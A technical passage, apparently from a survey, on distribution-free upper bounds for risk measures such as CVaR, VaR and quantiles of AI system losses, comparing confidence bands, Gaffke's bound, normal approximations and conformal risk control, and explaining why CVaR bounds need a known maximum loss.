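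The Berk-Jones band's advantage over the DKW band in the tails grows with the sample size. According to *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025), a Berk-Jones band has width of order (log log n)/n at either end, whereas a DKW band has width of order 1/√n everywhere. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the highest step of a DKW band is at 0.966, and a rough calculation from the large-sample formula of Moscovich and colleagues puts the highest Berk-Jones step at about 0.994. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026), which uses bands to certify models after a selection step, plots both types and finds the Berk-Jones band tighter in the tails but wider around the centre. It also finds that DKW sometimes gives slightly better guarantees at intermediate levels.

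Dümbgen and Wellner designed a band without this weakness in the centre. *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014) proves that, for large enough n, it is everywhere at least as good as Owen's and much more accurate in the middle. However, the paper also reports that for n up to 10,000, the new band's margin at the most extreme ranks was between 1.5 and 2 times Owen's. Someone bounding a CVaR from a few thousand losses would therefore get a looser bound by switching.

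### Computing the critical value

A trial value of c determines the heights through the Beta distributions. The probability that all n sorted uniform numbers exceed their heights is then n! times a nested integral, with one integral for each rank. Wald and Wolfowitz evaluated such an integral for n = 6 in 1939. Noé and Vandewiele tabulated results up to n = 100 in 1968, but their formula multiplies huge binomial coefficients by tiny numbers and becomes unstable above about n = 120.

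Each uniform number lies above its height if, for every i, fewer than i of the numbers lie below bᵢ. A program can compute the probability of this by going through the heights in increasing order and keeping a list of the probabilities of each possible count of numbers below the current height. At bᵢ, it updates the list using binomial probabilities for the numbers between the last height and this one, then deletes the counts of i or more. The probabilities that remain after the last height add up to the answer, and the calculation takes about n³ operations.

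Moscovich (2020), in *Fast calculation of p-values for one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov type statistics*, reduced the number of operations to order n². He replaces the count by a Poisson process, in which the chance of passing a given number of points depends only on the length of the interval. This lets him jump over many heights at a time and then subtract the probability of paths that broke a limit during the jump. A calculation for n = 10,000 takes 0.15 seconds. Since the probability of clearing all heights falls as c rises, bisection finds the critical value in a few dozen such calculations.

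Simulation is a simpler method. *Show Your Work with Confidence* draws sets of uniform numbers, computes the test statistic for each, and reads the critical value off the resulting distribution. This is accurate enough at δ = 0.1, but Moscovich warns that simulation can be slow and imprecise when the probability is small and n is large. Developers who compare hundreds of candidate settings need such small probabilities. Large-sample formulas are not a safe substitute because they converge very slowly. For n = 20 and δ = 0.1, the formula of Moscovich and colleagues gives c = 0.016 instead of 0.012, and heights based on it would be too high to be valid.

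### A worked example with the 20 toxicity scores

The table gives the heights for some of the 20 scores at δ = 0.1.

| Rank | Score | Empirical CDF | Kolmogorov-Smirnov height | Berk-Jones height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.268 | 0.245 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.518 | 0.475 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.568 | 0.529 |
| 19 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
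| 20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.768 | 0.801 |

These heights limit the CDF only at the observed scores. Between two scores, the staircase stays at the lower one's height, because a CDF never falls. Above the highest score, it stays at b₂₀ until the maximum possible loss, 1 on this scale, where it jumps to 1. Erik Learned-Miller and Philip Thomas call this the conservative completion in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019). It has the greatest mean of all the distributions that satisfy the constraints. If the loss had no known maximum, the staircase would never reach 1, and the bounds on the mean and CVaR would be infinite.

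The VaR bound at level β is the first score at which the band's height is at least β. For β = 0.8, the Berk-Jones band is just high enough at the 20th score, so the bound is 0.90. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov band stops at 0.768 and passes 0.8 only at the maximum possible loss, so its bound is an uninformative 1.

For the CVaR at level 0.75, one averages the staircase's quantiles from 0.75 to 1. With the Berk-Jones heights, the quantile is 0.90 for levels between 0.75 and 0.801 and 1 above that, so the bound is

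(0.051 × 0.90 + 0.199 × 1) / 0.25 ≈ 0.98

The mean of the five worst scores is 0.39. From twenty scores, we cannot rule out that nearly a fifth of all answers are worse than any in the sample, and the bound assigns all of those the maximum toxicity.

The constant-width band bounds the mean in the same way. Moving the empirical CDF down by ε has the same effect as replacing the lowest fraction ε of the sample with maximum losses. With losses between 0 and 1, that raises the mean by at most ε, which is Hoeffding's margin. For the 20 scores, DKW bounds the mean by 0.366, slightly below Hoeffding's 0.370, and the same band also bounds every other measure.

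### Truncated bands for CVaR and VaR intervals

The CVaR at level 0.75 depends only on quantiles above 0.75, but the Berk-Jones band uses part of δ to cover the low scores. Snell and colleagues therefore use a one-sided truncated statistic, which takes the smallest pᵢ only over ranks k and above. Because fewer ranks can fail, the critical value rises, and so do the remaining heights. They choose k as the smallest rank whose new height is at least the lowest quantile level the measure uses.

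In the example k is 19, so only the two highest scores remain, and the calculation is short enough to check by hand. The heights can fail in two separate ways. Either all 20 uniform numbers lie below b₂₀, or 19 of them lie below b₁₉ and one lies above b₂₀. The total probability is

b₂₀²⁰ + 20 × b₁₉¹⁹ × (1 − b₂₀)

With c = 0.066, the heights are b₁₉ = 0.797 and b₂₀ = 0.873, and the two terms, 0.066 and 0.034, add up to δ = 0.1. Each rank still in the test is now allowed a 6.6 percent chance of failing, instead of 1.2 percent.

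For an interval of VaR levels, the two-sided version also drops the ranks above the one whose height reaches the interval's upper end. The measure does not depend on quantiles above that point, so the maximum loss no longer matters either.

The next table shows each method's bounds for the 20 scores. The last column uses a different order statistic for each quantile, and each of its entries is valid only for a level the developer chose in advance.

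| Measure | Value in the sample | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Berk-Jones | Truncated Berk-Jones | Single order statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.67 | – |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| VaR at level 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| VaR at level 0.8 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| CVaR at level 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | – |

The truncated band gives the lowest CVaR bound but by far the worst bounds on the median and the mean. With only 20 scores, the full Berk-Jones band is hardly better than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov band, because its advantage is at the extreme ranks and appears only in larger samples.

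### Choosing among many candidates

A developer with m candidate settings, such as m thresholds for a toxicity filter, can compute the losses of each on the same calibration cases and draw a staircase for each at level δ/m instead of δ. Each staircase fails with probability at most δ/m, so the chance that any of them fails is at most m × δ/m = δ. All the bounds therefore hold together with probability at least 1−δ, and the developer can pick the candidate with the lowest bound on the measure of interest without adjusting that bound further.

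This is Bonferroni's correction again, and it can considerably weaken bounds on high quantiles. Snell and colleagues compared 500 thresholds using 500 calibration cases and δ = 0.05, so each band had to hold with probability 0.9999. At that level, even a single order statistic can bound quantiles only up to 0.982, compared with 0.994 for one fixed threshold.

Much of this correction is unnecessary, because two neighbouring thresholds produce almost the same losses and their bands fail on almost the same samples. The correction adds up the failure probabilities as if the bands never failed together. When losses can only fall as the setting becomes more cautious, the one-point argument of Bates and colleagues removes the need for the correction. The argument applies to any distortion risk measure, because a measure with non-negative weights falls whenever all the losses fall. But the guarantee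 covers only the measure and the limit α that the developer fixed in advance, since another measure reaches its limit at a different setting.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the data

With a full band, the developer does not have to choose the measure in advance. Suppose a developer plans to report the CVaR at level 0.9, finds that the bound is 1, and reports the VaR at level 0.8 instead. If each bound were built for one measure, this would be cherry-picking, and the stated δ would be wrong. With a band it is legitimate, because all the bounds hold whenever the band does. Even after choosing a candidate for its CVaR, the developer can report its mean or median with the same confidence. Snell and colleagues have in mind a regulator or auditor who changes the reporting requirements after testing.

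*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies the same idea to prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a guaranteed probability. A band on the CDF makes the guarantee hold for all probability levels at once, so a user who finds the sets too large can choose a lower probability to get smaller ones.

The developer must still choose the loss function, δ, the list of candidates, the type of band and the range of any truncated band before seeing the data. A developer who computes both a Kolmogorov-Smirnov and a Berk-Jones bound and reports the lower of the two may have a failure probability of up to 2δ. Comparing the bands' heights beforehand is fine, because the heights do not depend on the losses. A truncated band remains valid for measures outside its range, but its bounds on them can be loose, as the 0.60 bound on the median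 shows.

Validity does not prevent selective reporting, since a developer can truthfully certify the median and omit the CVaR. An auditor who has the whole confidence band can compute the CVaR bound without running new tests, which is a good reason to ask for the band.

### What the flexibility costs

A band must fail with probability at most δ over all quantiles together, including those that a particular measure never uses. This can loosen the bound on that measure, and the effect is clearest for the VaR at level 0.75. The single order statistic allots the whole 10 percent failure probability to one rank and gives a bound of 0.20, while the Berk-Jones band allots 1.2 percent to that rank and gives 0.90.

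Band-based bounds are looser still for measures that average losses, such as the mean and CVaR. A band fails if the true CDF falls below it at any point, but the resulting bound on the mean or CVaR fails only if these shortfalls outweigh the margin by which the CDF exceeds the band elsewhere. In a test with one fixed image classifier and δ = 0.05, Snell and colleagues found that the Berk-Jones band failed in 2 percent of 1,000 trials and the bound on the risk measure failed in none. The band explains only part of this looseness, since any distribution-free bound must also hold for distributions much less favorable than the one in the test.

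Shi and colleagues criticise the approach on these grounds and write that it often overestimates the risk. Snell and colleagues accept that methods aimed at the mean or at one quantile can be tighter when the developer knows the target beforehand. On their image data, the bound on the mean was 0.088 with a Berk-Jones band and 0.055 with the method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. They recommend the band for CVaR and VaR intervals, which had no dedicated distribution-free method in that literature at the time, and for developers who expect to be asked about more than one measure.

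## Proofs and approximations for bounds aimed at one risk measure

A developer who will report only the CVaR does not need a band over every quantile and can get a much lower bound by using all of δ for that one measure. Some methods for doing this are proven valid at every sample size, others only in the limit of very large samples, and one has a proof with a doubtful step.

### CVaR as the smallest of many means

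Rockafellar and Uryasev's work on portfolios rests on a formula that reduces CVaR to a mean. For a loss X and a level β,

CVaR = min over t of ( t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / (1−β) )

The expression in brackets is smallest when t is the β-quantile. For the 20 toxicity scores and β = 0.75, the average excess over t = 0.10 is 0.0735, which gives 0.10 + 0.0735/0.25 = 0.39, the sample CVaR. With t = 0.20 the result is 0.42. A poor choice of t can only make the expression larger than the CVaR, so a valid bound on the mean excess over any t gives a valid bound on the CVaR.

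Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the developer fixes t before seeing them. The excess then lies between 0 and 1−t, so by Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1−δ,

CVaR ≤ t + ( average excess + (1−t)ε ) / (1−β), where ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The best t is the true quantile, which the developer does not know. The DKW inequality lets the developer pick t after looking at the data, with no further correction to the formula. The mean excess over t is the area between the CDF and 1 to the right of t. With probability at least 1−δ, the true CDF is nowhere more than ε below the empirical one, so this area is at most (1−t)ε larger than its empirical value for every t at once. Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller published a CVaR bound of this kind in 2019. Their bound amounts to computing the CVaR on a DKW staircase.

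Dividing by 1−β makes the margin very wide at high levels. At level 0.99, it can be 100 times Hoeffding's margin for the mean. Much of that is waste, because the excess over the β-quantile is zero in all but a share 1−β of cases and so varies little, which Hoeffding's inequality ignores. David Brown's inequality from 2007 does better here. For continuously distributed losses between 0 and 1, the true CVaR exceeds the sample CVaR by at most

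√( 5 ln(3/δ) / ((1−β)n) )

with probability at least 1−δ. The constants are large, so the inequality helps only far out in the tail. With δ = 0.1 and 20,000 losses, Brown's margin at level 0.99 is 0.29, while the DKW margin can be as large as 0.76. At level 0.75 with 2,000 losses, Brown's margin is 0.18 and the DKW margin is at most 0.10.

For the 20 scores, neither method can rule out a CVaR of 1.

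### A normal margin around the sample estimate

Chen and colleagues estimate the sampling error directly. An L-statistic, like a sample mean, is approximately normally distributed when the sample is large. Their bound is therefore the estimate plus a normal margin,

R̂ + z·σ̂/√n

where z is the (1−δ)-quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.28 for δ = 0.1.

To compute σ̂ for CVaR, the developer raises every loss below the β-quantile to that quantile, takes the standard deviation of the new list, and divides by 1−β. For the 20 scores at level 0.75, the developer raises the 15 lowest scores to 0.10. The new list has a standard deviation of 0.20, so σ̂ is 0.82, the margin is 0.23 and the bound is 0.63. The truncated Berk-Jones band gave 0.89.

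Chen and colleagues describe their guarantees as finite-sample in the introduction, but their main theorem is asymptotic. As n grows, the probability that the true risk is at most α approaches a value of at least 1−δ, and the theorem gives no guarantee at any fixed sample size. They use the one-point argument of Bates and colleagues to turn a bound at one λ into a guarantee for the chosen λ.

For example, suppose that 1 percent of outputs are severe failures that score 1 and the others score close to 0, so that the CVaR at level 0.95 is about 0.2. A sample of 200 outputs has a 13 percent chance of containing no failures. The estimate and the margin are both close to 0 in such a sample, so the bound fails 13 percent of the time even if the developer asked for a failure rate of 5 percent. With 1,000 outputs, the bound still fails about 7 percent of the time.

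The mean is also an L-statistic, and for the mean the method gives the textbook margin of z standard errors. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) checks the two-sided version of that margin, the Wald interval, by enumerating every possible sample from 3,321 distributions over the values 0, ½ and 1. In the worst case, the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true mean only 6 percent of the time with 5 draws and 31 percent with 30. These figures match a distribution in which one value has probability 1/80. Thirty draws miss that value 69 percent of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single point.

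The theorem also assumes that the loss has a continuous distribution with a positive density over its whole range. Chen and colleagues' loss violates this assumption because it is exactly 0 whenever the filter blocks every answer. This matters little for CVaR, since the normal limit requires little more than a unique β-quantile.

A more practical problem is an apparent misprint. For a general distortion risk measure with weights ψ, the variance should be

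σ̂² = Σᵢ Σⱼ ψ(i/n) ψ(j/n) ( min(i,j)/n − ij/n² ) dᵢ dⱼ

where dᵢ is the gap between the i-th smallest loss and the next. This follows from the double integral that Chen and colleagues give first. But in the sum they then print, in the preprint of February 2025, the factor 1/n² stands in place of the two gaps. That cannot be right, because doubling every loss should double σ̂, and the printed sum does not depend on the losses at all. For the mean it always comes to about 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For the CVaR of the 20 scores, it would give a margin of 0.08 instead of 0.23.

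The separate formula for CVaR does not have this problem. But the algorithm in the preprint refers to the printed sum, and Shi and colleagues repeat that sum when they describe the version of the method they tested. If their code follows it, the misprint may partly explain why the method missed its target in their experiments. Anyone who implements the method should restore the missing gaps to the sum.

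For a quantile, the margin from a normal approximation depends on the density of the losses at that quantile, which is hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues use the bootstrap, which recalculates the quantile on 1,000 datasets resampled from the original. A single order statistic gives an exact bound without estimating the density, so there is little reason to accept the bootstrap approximation.

### Random weights and Gaffke's bound

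In 2005 Norbert Gaffke proposed a bound on the mean that is nearly as tight as the normal margin and turned out to be valid at every sample size. For losses between 0 and 1, the developer computes it as follows.

1. Add one extra loss, equal to the maximum of 1, to the n calibration losses.
2. Place n points at random on a line of length 1. They cut it into n+1 pieces, whose lengths serve as random weights. (Such weights have a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1.)
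3. Compute the weighted average of the n+1 losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and take the (1−δ)-quantile of the averages as the bound.

For the 20 scores and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.25, compared with 0.37 for Hoeffding's bound. For losses that are always 0 or 1, Gaffke's method gives the Clopper-Pearson bound, which statisticians have long used as the exact bound for a proportion.

The staircases used to prove confidence bands explain why Gaffke's method is plausible. If the developer knew the true height F(X₍ᵢ₎) of the CDF at each calibration loss, the staircase with those heights would never rise above the CDF, so its mean would always be a valid bound. The heights are unknown, but they have the same distribution as sorted uniform random numbers, so the method draws such numbers and computes the mean of the resulting staircase.

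However, the true heights are not independent of the losses. When a sample contains few bad cases, its true heights are low, but random heights drawn separately do not reflect this. Knowing the distribution of the heights is therefore not enough to prove the bound, and Gaffke could only conjecture it. In 2019, Learned-Miller and Thomas proved it in special cases such as yes-or-no losses. Vlassis and Thomas proved it in full in July 2026.

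Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, state the theorem as follows. Let Z₁ to Zₙ be independent and non-negative, each with a mean of at most 1, and let D₁ to Dₙ be random weights as above, with the remaining weight on a zero. Define

K = P( Z₁D₁ + … + ZₙDₙ ≤ 1 )

where the probability is over the weights only. Then K is at most δ with probability at most δ. To test whether the mean loss could be as high as μ, one sets Zᵢ = (1−Xᵢ)/(1−μ) and rejects μ if K is at most δ. The bound is the point above which the test rejects every μ. With a single observation the test is Markov's inequality. The observations must be independent, but they need not have the same distribution.

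Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026), in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, prove that no valid bound that ranks possible samples in the same order as Gaffke's can improve on it. Ming and colleagues show that as n grows, the width of the two-sided interval approaches that of the normal interval. They also prove that for every n of 2 or more, another valid test gives a p-value that is never larger than that of Gaffke's test and sometimes smaller. For larger n, though, their improved test differs from Gaffke's only when all but two of the observations equal 1, so it has not led to a generally shorter interval.

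In Abraham's enumeration, with samples of up to 30, Gaffke's interval was the shortest of those that kept their stated coverage. It was 17 to 20 percent shorter than the interval by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas and 19 to 37 percent shorter than the interval from a DKW band.

Simulating the weights is slow when δ is small. If a developer divides δ = 0.05 among 500 candidate settings, each bound depends on a tail probability of 0.0001, and estimating that to within 1 percent takes about 100 million draws. Abraham's algorithm replaces the simulation with a numerical integral and takes less than a millisecond for any sample size if the losses take a limited number of values, as ratings on a scale do.

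Gaffke's method can also bound the CVaR if the developer fixes t in advance. The excess max(X−t, 0) is then a bounded loss, so the method bounds its mean, and the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev converts this into a bound on the CVaR. For example, if the developer chose t = 0.1 using older data, the random weights apply to the 20 excesses and the largest possible excess, 0.9. The 90th percentile of the weighted averages is 0.189, so the bound on the CVaR is 0.1 + 0.189/0.25 = 0.86.

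The next table compares this method with the others at level 0.75 and δ = 0.1. The third column assumes a sample of 2,000 scores in the same proportions as the original 20, so the sample CVaR is 0.39 in both cases.

| Method | 20 scores | 2,000 scores | Valid at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown's inequality | 1 | 0.58 | every n |
| DKW inequality, best t | 1 | 0.48 | every n |
| Gaffke's bound, t fixed at 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.42 | every n |
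| L-statistic with normal margin | 0.63 | 0.42 | large n only |

With 2,000 scores, the exact bound is almost as tight as the normal approximation. With 20 it is much looser, but the approximation is also least reliable there. The bounds depend little on the choice of t. If the developer had fixed t at 0.2, they would have been 0.83 and 0.44.

One way to avoid choosing t is to draw the random weights, compute the CVaR of the weighted sample directly, and take the (1−δ)-quantile of the results. The Vlassis-Thomas theorem does not prove that this gives a valid bound. For any draw of the weights, the CVaR is a minimum over t, so it is never above the value at a fixed t. The resulting quantile is therefore no higher than Gaffke's bound for any fixed t (at most 0.83 for the 20 scores). The theorem covers Gaffke's bound, and a smaller value needs a separate proof.

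*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) uses the same random weights to make a Bayesian inference about the mean loss from one particular calibration sample, treating the unknown heights as uncertain quantities. The 90 percent point is then a Bayesian bound: given these data, the mean loss is below it with probability at least 0.9. Under a frequentist guarantee, a developer who repeats the whole procedure on new samples will be right at least 90 percent of the time. Neither guarantee implies the other in general, but for the mean, the theorem of Vlassis and Thomas now proves the frequentist one too. The same calculation gives Bayesian bounds on the CVaR and every other weighted average of quantiles, but the theorem does not give those bounds a frequentist guarantee.

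### Bounding the risk of a batch

The occupancy method of Shi and colleagues also uses random allocations, but it targets the risk of a batch of m future cases. The n calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n+1 bins, and each future loss falls into one of them. Before anyone sees the data, every ordering of the n+m losses is equally likely. Each list of the number of future losses in each bin corresponds to exactly one pattern of calibration and future losses in the ordering, so every list has probability 1/C(m+n, n). With two calibration losses and two future ones, there are six lists, each with probability 1/6.

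For each list, the method rounds every future loss up to the top of its bin and computes the risk measure for the batch. The bound is the (1−δ)-quantile of these values. For realistic sizes there are too many lists to go through, but choosing n of m+n positions at random produces one list with the right probability. With 10,000 random lists, the estimated distribution of the risk is everywhere within 0.02 of the exact one with probability above 99.9 percent.

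Shi and colleagues state their theorem for the risk of the whole population, but their proof concerns the risk of the batch, which can be very different. Consider a batch of one case, with δ = 0.1 and the mean as the risk measure. With 99 calibration losses, the bound is the 90th smallest. If 5 percent of outputs have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the population mean is 0.05, but the bound is 0 unless the sample contains at least 10 losses of 1, which happens less than 3 percent of the time. The bound is therefore below the population mean more than 97 percent of the time, although a bound of 0 still holds for the next loss 95 percent of the time. The batch size m therefore has to be the number of cases that the guarantee is meant to cover.

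The proof for the batch is also open to question. It ranks all the lists by the risk each would produce and treats the rank of the true list as uniformly distributed. The true list is equally likely to be any of them on average over calibration samples, but not once the calibration losses are known, because a future loss is more likely to land in a wide bin than in a narrow one. This doesn't matter for a single quantile, because the ranking is then the same for every calibration sample. For the mean, the CVaR and intervals of VaR levels, the ranking depends on the calibration losses.

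The smallest case shows the effect. Suppose the losses are uniform between 0 and 1, the risk measure is the mean, and δ = 0.5. Let a and b be the two calibration losses, with a below b, and suppose there are two future losses. After rounding up, the six lists give these totals:

2a, a+b, a+1, 2b, b+1, 2

The bound is half of the third-smallest total, which is the smaller of a+1, when one future loss falls below a and one above b, and 2b, when both fall between a and b. The total 2b is smaller when the gap between a and b is narrower than the gap between b and 1, which is exactly when two future losses are unlikely to land between a and b. The total a+1 is smaller when the gap above b is narrower. In both cases, the third-smallest total requires a future loss in the narrower gap.

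As a result, the true list ranks among the lowest three with probability 19/48, or 40 percent, and not the 50 percent that the proof requires. The final bound nevertheless holds in this example, with probability 5/8, because rounding every loss up to the top of its bin adds enough slack. The theorem could therefore be true even though this step is not. One case of it is certainly true. As m grows, the batch becomes the population, and for the mean the method turns into Gaffke's bound, which Vlassis and Thomas proved valid. (The limiting formula in the paper's appendix uses the bottom of each bin where the rest of the method uses the top. Read literally, it would leave out the maximum loss and give a lower bound without that proof.)

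For CVaR, Shi and colleagues have another result that does not depend on the doubtful step. If the losses have a density that is bounded above and away from zero, then for a fixed batch size the bound approaches the best possible one as n grows, with an error of order 1/√n. Unless someone repairs the proof, the occupancy method has only a large-sample justification for CVaR, similar to the L-statistic's. In the image and text experiments, its measured coverage in small samples was much better than the L-statistic's.

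### Guarantees that hold on average

Without a failure probability δ, the bounds are lower and the proofs are often simpler. For a quantile, the rule from *Conformal Risk Control* applies to the yes-or-no loss of exceeding α, and it accepts a setting λ if

(number of calibration losses above α + 1) / (n+1) ≤ 1−β

When losses can only fall as the setting becomes more cautious, the next loss exceeds α with probability at most 1−β.

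For a fixed setting, this is equivalent to reporting the k-th smallest loss, where k is β(n+1) rounded up. At β = 0.75 that is the 16th of the 20 scores, which is 0.12, whereas the high-probability bound was 0.20. At β = 0.9 it is the 19th score, which is 0.60, whereas none of the scores was a valid high-probability bound.

This guarantee is about the next loss and does not imply that the quantile is at most α on average. Shi and colleagues aim to keep the average quantile at most α, and to do the same for the CVaR. They average the rounded-up risk over all the lists, instead of taking its (1−δ)-quantile, and choose a setting for which the average is at most α. With a batch of one and the mean as the risk measure, this is the rule from *Conformal Risk Control*, whose guarantee is proven.

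The proof for other measures again treats the lists as independent of the calibration losses, which can cause serious errors for quantiles. Suppose a setting c between 0 and 1 gives just over half of all cases a loss of c and the rest a loss of 0. The median loss of any very large batch is then c. A developer with 20 calibration cases wants the median to be at most 0.1 on average.

- If 10 of the 20 losses are 0, the median is c in 59 percent of the random lists, so the average is 0.59c and the rule allows c = 0.17.
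- If 14 or more are 0, which happens in 6 percent of samples, the average is below 0.1 even at c = 1, so the rule allows the riskiest setting there is.

Averaged over all calibration samples, the deployed system's median loss is 0.28, nearly three times the limit. The averages that Shi and colleagues measured stayed below α. The failure here comes from a large jump in the loss distribution at the quantile of interest, and their data evidently had no jump that large.

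For CVaR there is a rule with a sound proof. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, use the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev again, with t fixed in advance. They replace each loss L with

t + max(L − t, 0) / (1−β)

and apply the rule from *Conformal Risk Control* to the new losses and their maximum. The new losses are still monotone in λ, so the rule keeps their mean at or below α on average. Their mean is never below the CVaR, so the CVaR is at most α on average too. For the 20 scores with t = 0.1, the rule compares

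0.1 + (1.47 + 0.9) / (21 × 0.25) = 0.55

with α, where 1.47 is the total excess of the 20 scores over 0.1 and 0.9 is the largest possible excess. Gaffke's method, with the same t, gave 0.86. Both numbers come from the same random weighted averages. The on-average rule uses their mean, and Gaffke's bound uses their 90 percent point.

The proof requires that t not depend on the calibration losses. Yeh and colleagues recommend trying several values of t on a separate dataset, such as the training set, and keeping the one that allows the least cautious λ. In the example, choosing the best t on the calibration scores would lower the result only from 0.551 to 0.549, and the proof would no longer apply.

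The same proof works for a whole family of measures called optimized certainty equivalents, which have the form

R = min over t of ( t + E[φ(X − t)] )

where φ is a convex, non-decreasing function with φ(0) = 0 and slope 1 at that point (for functions with a kink at zero, 1 must lie between the slopes on the two sides). With φ(x) = x, R is the mean, and with φ(x) = max(x, 0)/(1−β) it is the CVaR. Another choice gives the entropic risk, which weights large losses exponentially. Quantiles are not in this family, which is why the method does not repair the on-average guarantee for the median in the example above.

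For CVaR, the losses need not all move in the same direction as λ changes. If an operator trades more electricity from a battery, for instance, losses may rise on some days and fall on others. Yeh and colleagues require that no loss exceeds t at the most cautious setting, and that t is at most α. A loss that falls as λ becomes less cautious therefore never exceeds t, so its transformed value is always t. The transformed losses are then still monotone, and only the losses that rise can change their average.

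The bound that Yeh and colleagues describe as certain has no δ, but it limits the risk only on average over calibration samples. If the risk is non-negative and its average limit is α, Markov's inequality implies that the true CVaR exceeds 2α in at most half of all calibration samples and 10α in at most a tenth. A developer who needs to know that a particular system is within its limit needs one of the high-probability bounds.

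A strict limit on the CVaR can also make a model less useful. Yeh and colleagues reduce this effect by taking the limit into account during training. They split each training batch in two, choose λ on one half with the rule above, and measure performance on the other half. They then adjust the model's parameters to improve that performance, accounting for how the parameters affect λ. A final calibration on data not used in training provides the guarantee.

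## Why CVaR bounds need a known maximum loss and quantile bounds do not

Every CVaR bound in the last two sections with a sound finite-sample proof uses the largest possible loss. The confidence bands assign it to all the probability above the highest calibration loss, Gaffke's method adds it to the sample as an extra case, and the inequalities of Hoeffding and Brown assume losses between 0 and 1. Without a known maximum, no finite upper bound on the CVaR can hold with a stated probability for every loss distribution, and the same is true of the mean. Quantile bounds do not need a known maximum.

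### A disaster too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose that a chatbot's losses normally lie between 0 and 1, but that one answer in 20,000 causes a disaster with a loss of 1,000,000. A developer calibrates on 1,000 answers. The probability that none of them is a disaster is

(1 − 0.00005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A sample without disasters looks exactly like a sample from a chatbot that never causes any. But the worst 5 percent of answers includes all the disasters, so at level 0.95 they raise the CVaR by

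εM/(1−β) = 0.00005 × 1,000,000 / 0.05 = 1,000

Here ε is the share of disasters and M is the loss from each. The mean rises by 50. The developer has a 95 percent chance of seeing only ordinary losses, and any bound below 1,000 is then wrong.

This example extends to a general proof. Suppose a method computes a number U from n losses, and U is at least the CVaR with probability at least 1−δ for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean. Let F be any such distribution and K any large number.

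1. Mix F with a small probability ε of a loss M, where M is so large that εM/(1−β) exceeds K. The CVaR of the mixture then exceeds K too.
2. The method is valid for the mixture, so on samples from it U is below K with probability at most δ.
3. A sample from the mixture contains no disaster with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, and is then an ordinary sample from F. The probability that U is below K is therefore at least (1−ε)ⁿ times as large for the mixture as for F.
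4. So for F itself, U is below K with probability at most δ/(1−ε)ⁿ. Since ε can be as small as one likes, with M growing to compensate, this probability is at most δ.

Since K was arbitrary, U is infinite with probability at least 1−δ, even if F is the loss distribution of a chatbot whose loss is always 0. Valid methods exist, but they are useless, such as one that, for δ = 0.05, reports infinity 95 percent of the time and 0 otherwise.

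### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

The result for the mean comes from Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove a modern version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. If data can take arbitrarily large values, a valid 95 percent confidence interval for the mean must contain any given number with probability at least 95 percent, whatever the true distribution, so its expected length is infinite. Their proof uses the same kind of mixture.

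Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, note that the theorem still holds if the mean, the variance and all higher moments are assumed finite. They also state a stronger form. If an interval is certain to be finite for even one distribution, then its coverage over all distributions has no positive lower limit. In the proof above, if U were always below K for the perfect chatbot, it would be wrong for the mixture with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ, which can be arbitrarily close to 1.

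The theorem is consistent with the large-sample results for the normal margin and the bootstrap, because the sample size those results need depends on the distribution. A million answers from the chatbot in the example would contain about 50 disasters, but 1,000 would usually contain none. Chen and colleagues write that they assume bounded losses for simplicity and that more involved proofs could relax the assumption. That is true of their large-sample theorem, but no proof could remove the assumption from a guarantee at a fixed sample size.

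Knowing the maximum loss does not help if the method ignores it. If every loss doubles, the normal-margin bound doubles as well. So if that bound were valid for all losses between 0 and 1, it would also be valid for losses between 0 and B even if B were unknown, which the theorem rules out. Romano and Wolf show that the bootstrap fails too, because no resample can contain a rare loss that the original sample missed.

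Lower bounds do not need a known maximum loss, because large losses in a sample are evidence of a high mean, whereas their absence is only weak evidence of a low one. Ming and colleagues need only non-negative data to test whether a mean is at most some value, but they need a known range to turn such tests into an interval. For CVaR, *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) gives the lower counterpart of Thomas and Learned-Miller's upper bound, starting from the largest loss in the sample instead of the end of the range. For the 20 toxicity scores at level 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.07, and it would be the same if toxicity had no maximum. An auditor can therefore prove that a system's tail is bad without assuming a maximum loss, but needs that assumption to prove that the tail is good.

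### Why a quantile escapes

The order-statistic bound on the β-quantile is the kth smallest loss, with k chosen so that P(Binomial(n, β) ≥ k) ≤ δ. This probability does not depend on the size of the losses, because a loss falls strictly below the β-quantile with probability at most β, whatever the distribution. For n = 1,000, β = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the 962nd smallest loss is a valid bound, whether the losses are bounded toxicity ratings or unbounded sums of money.

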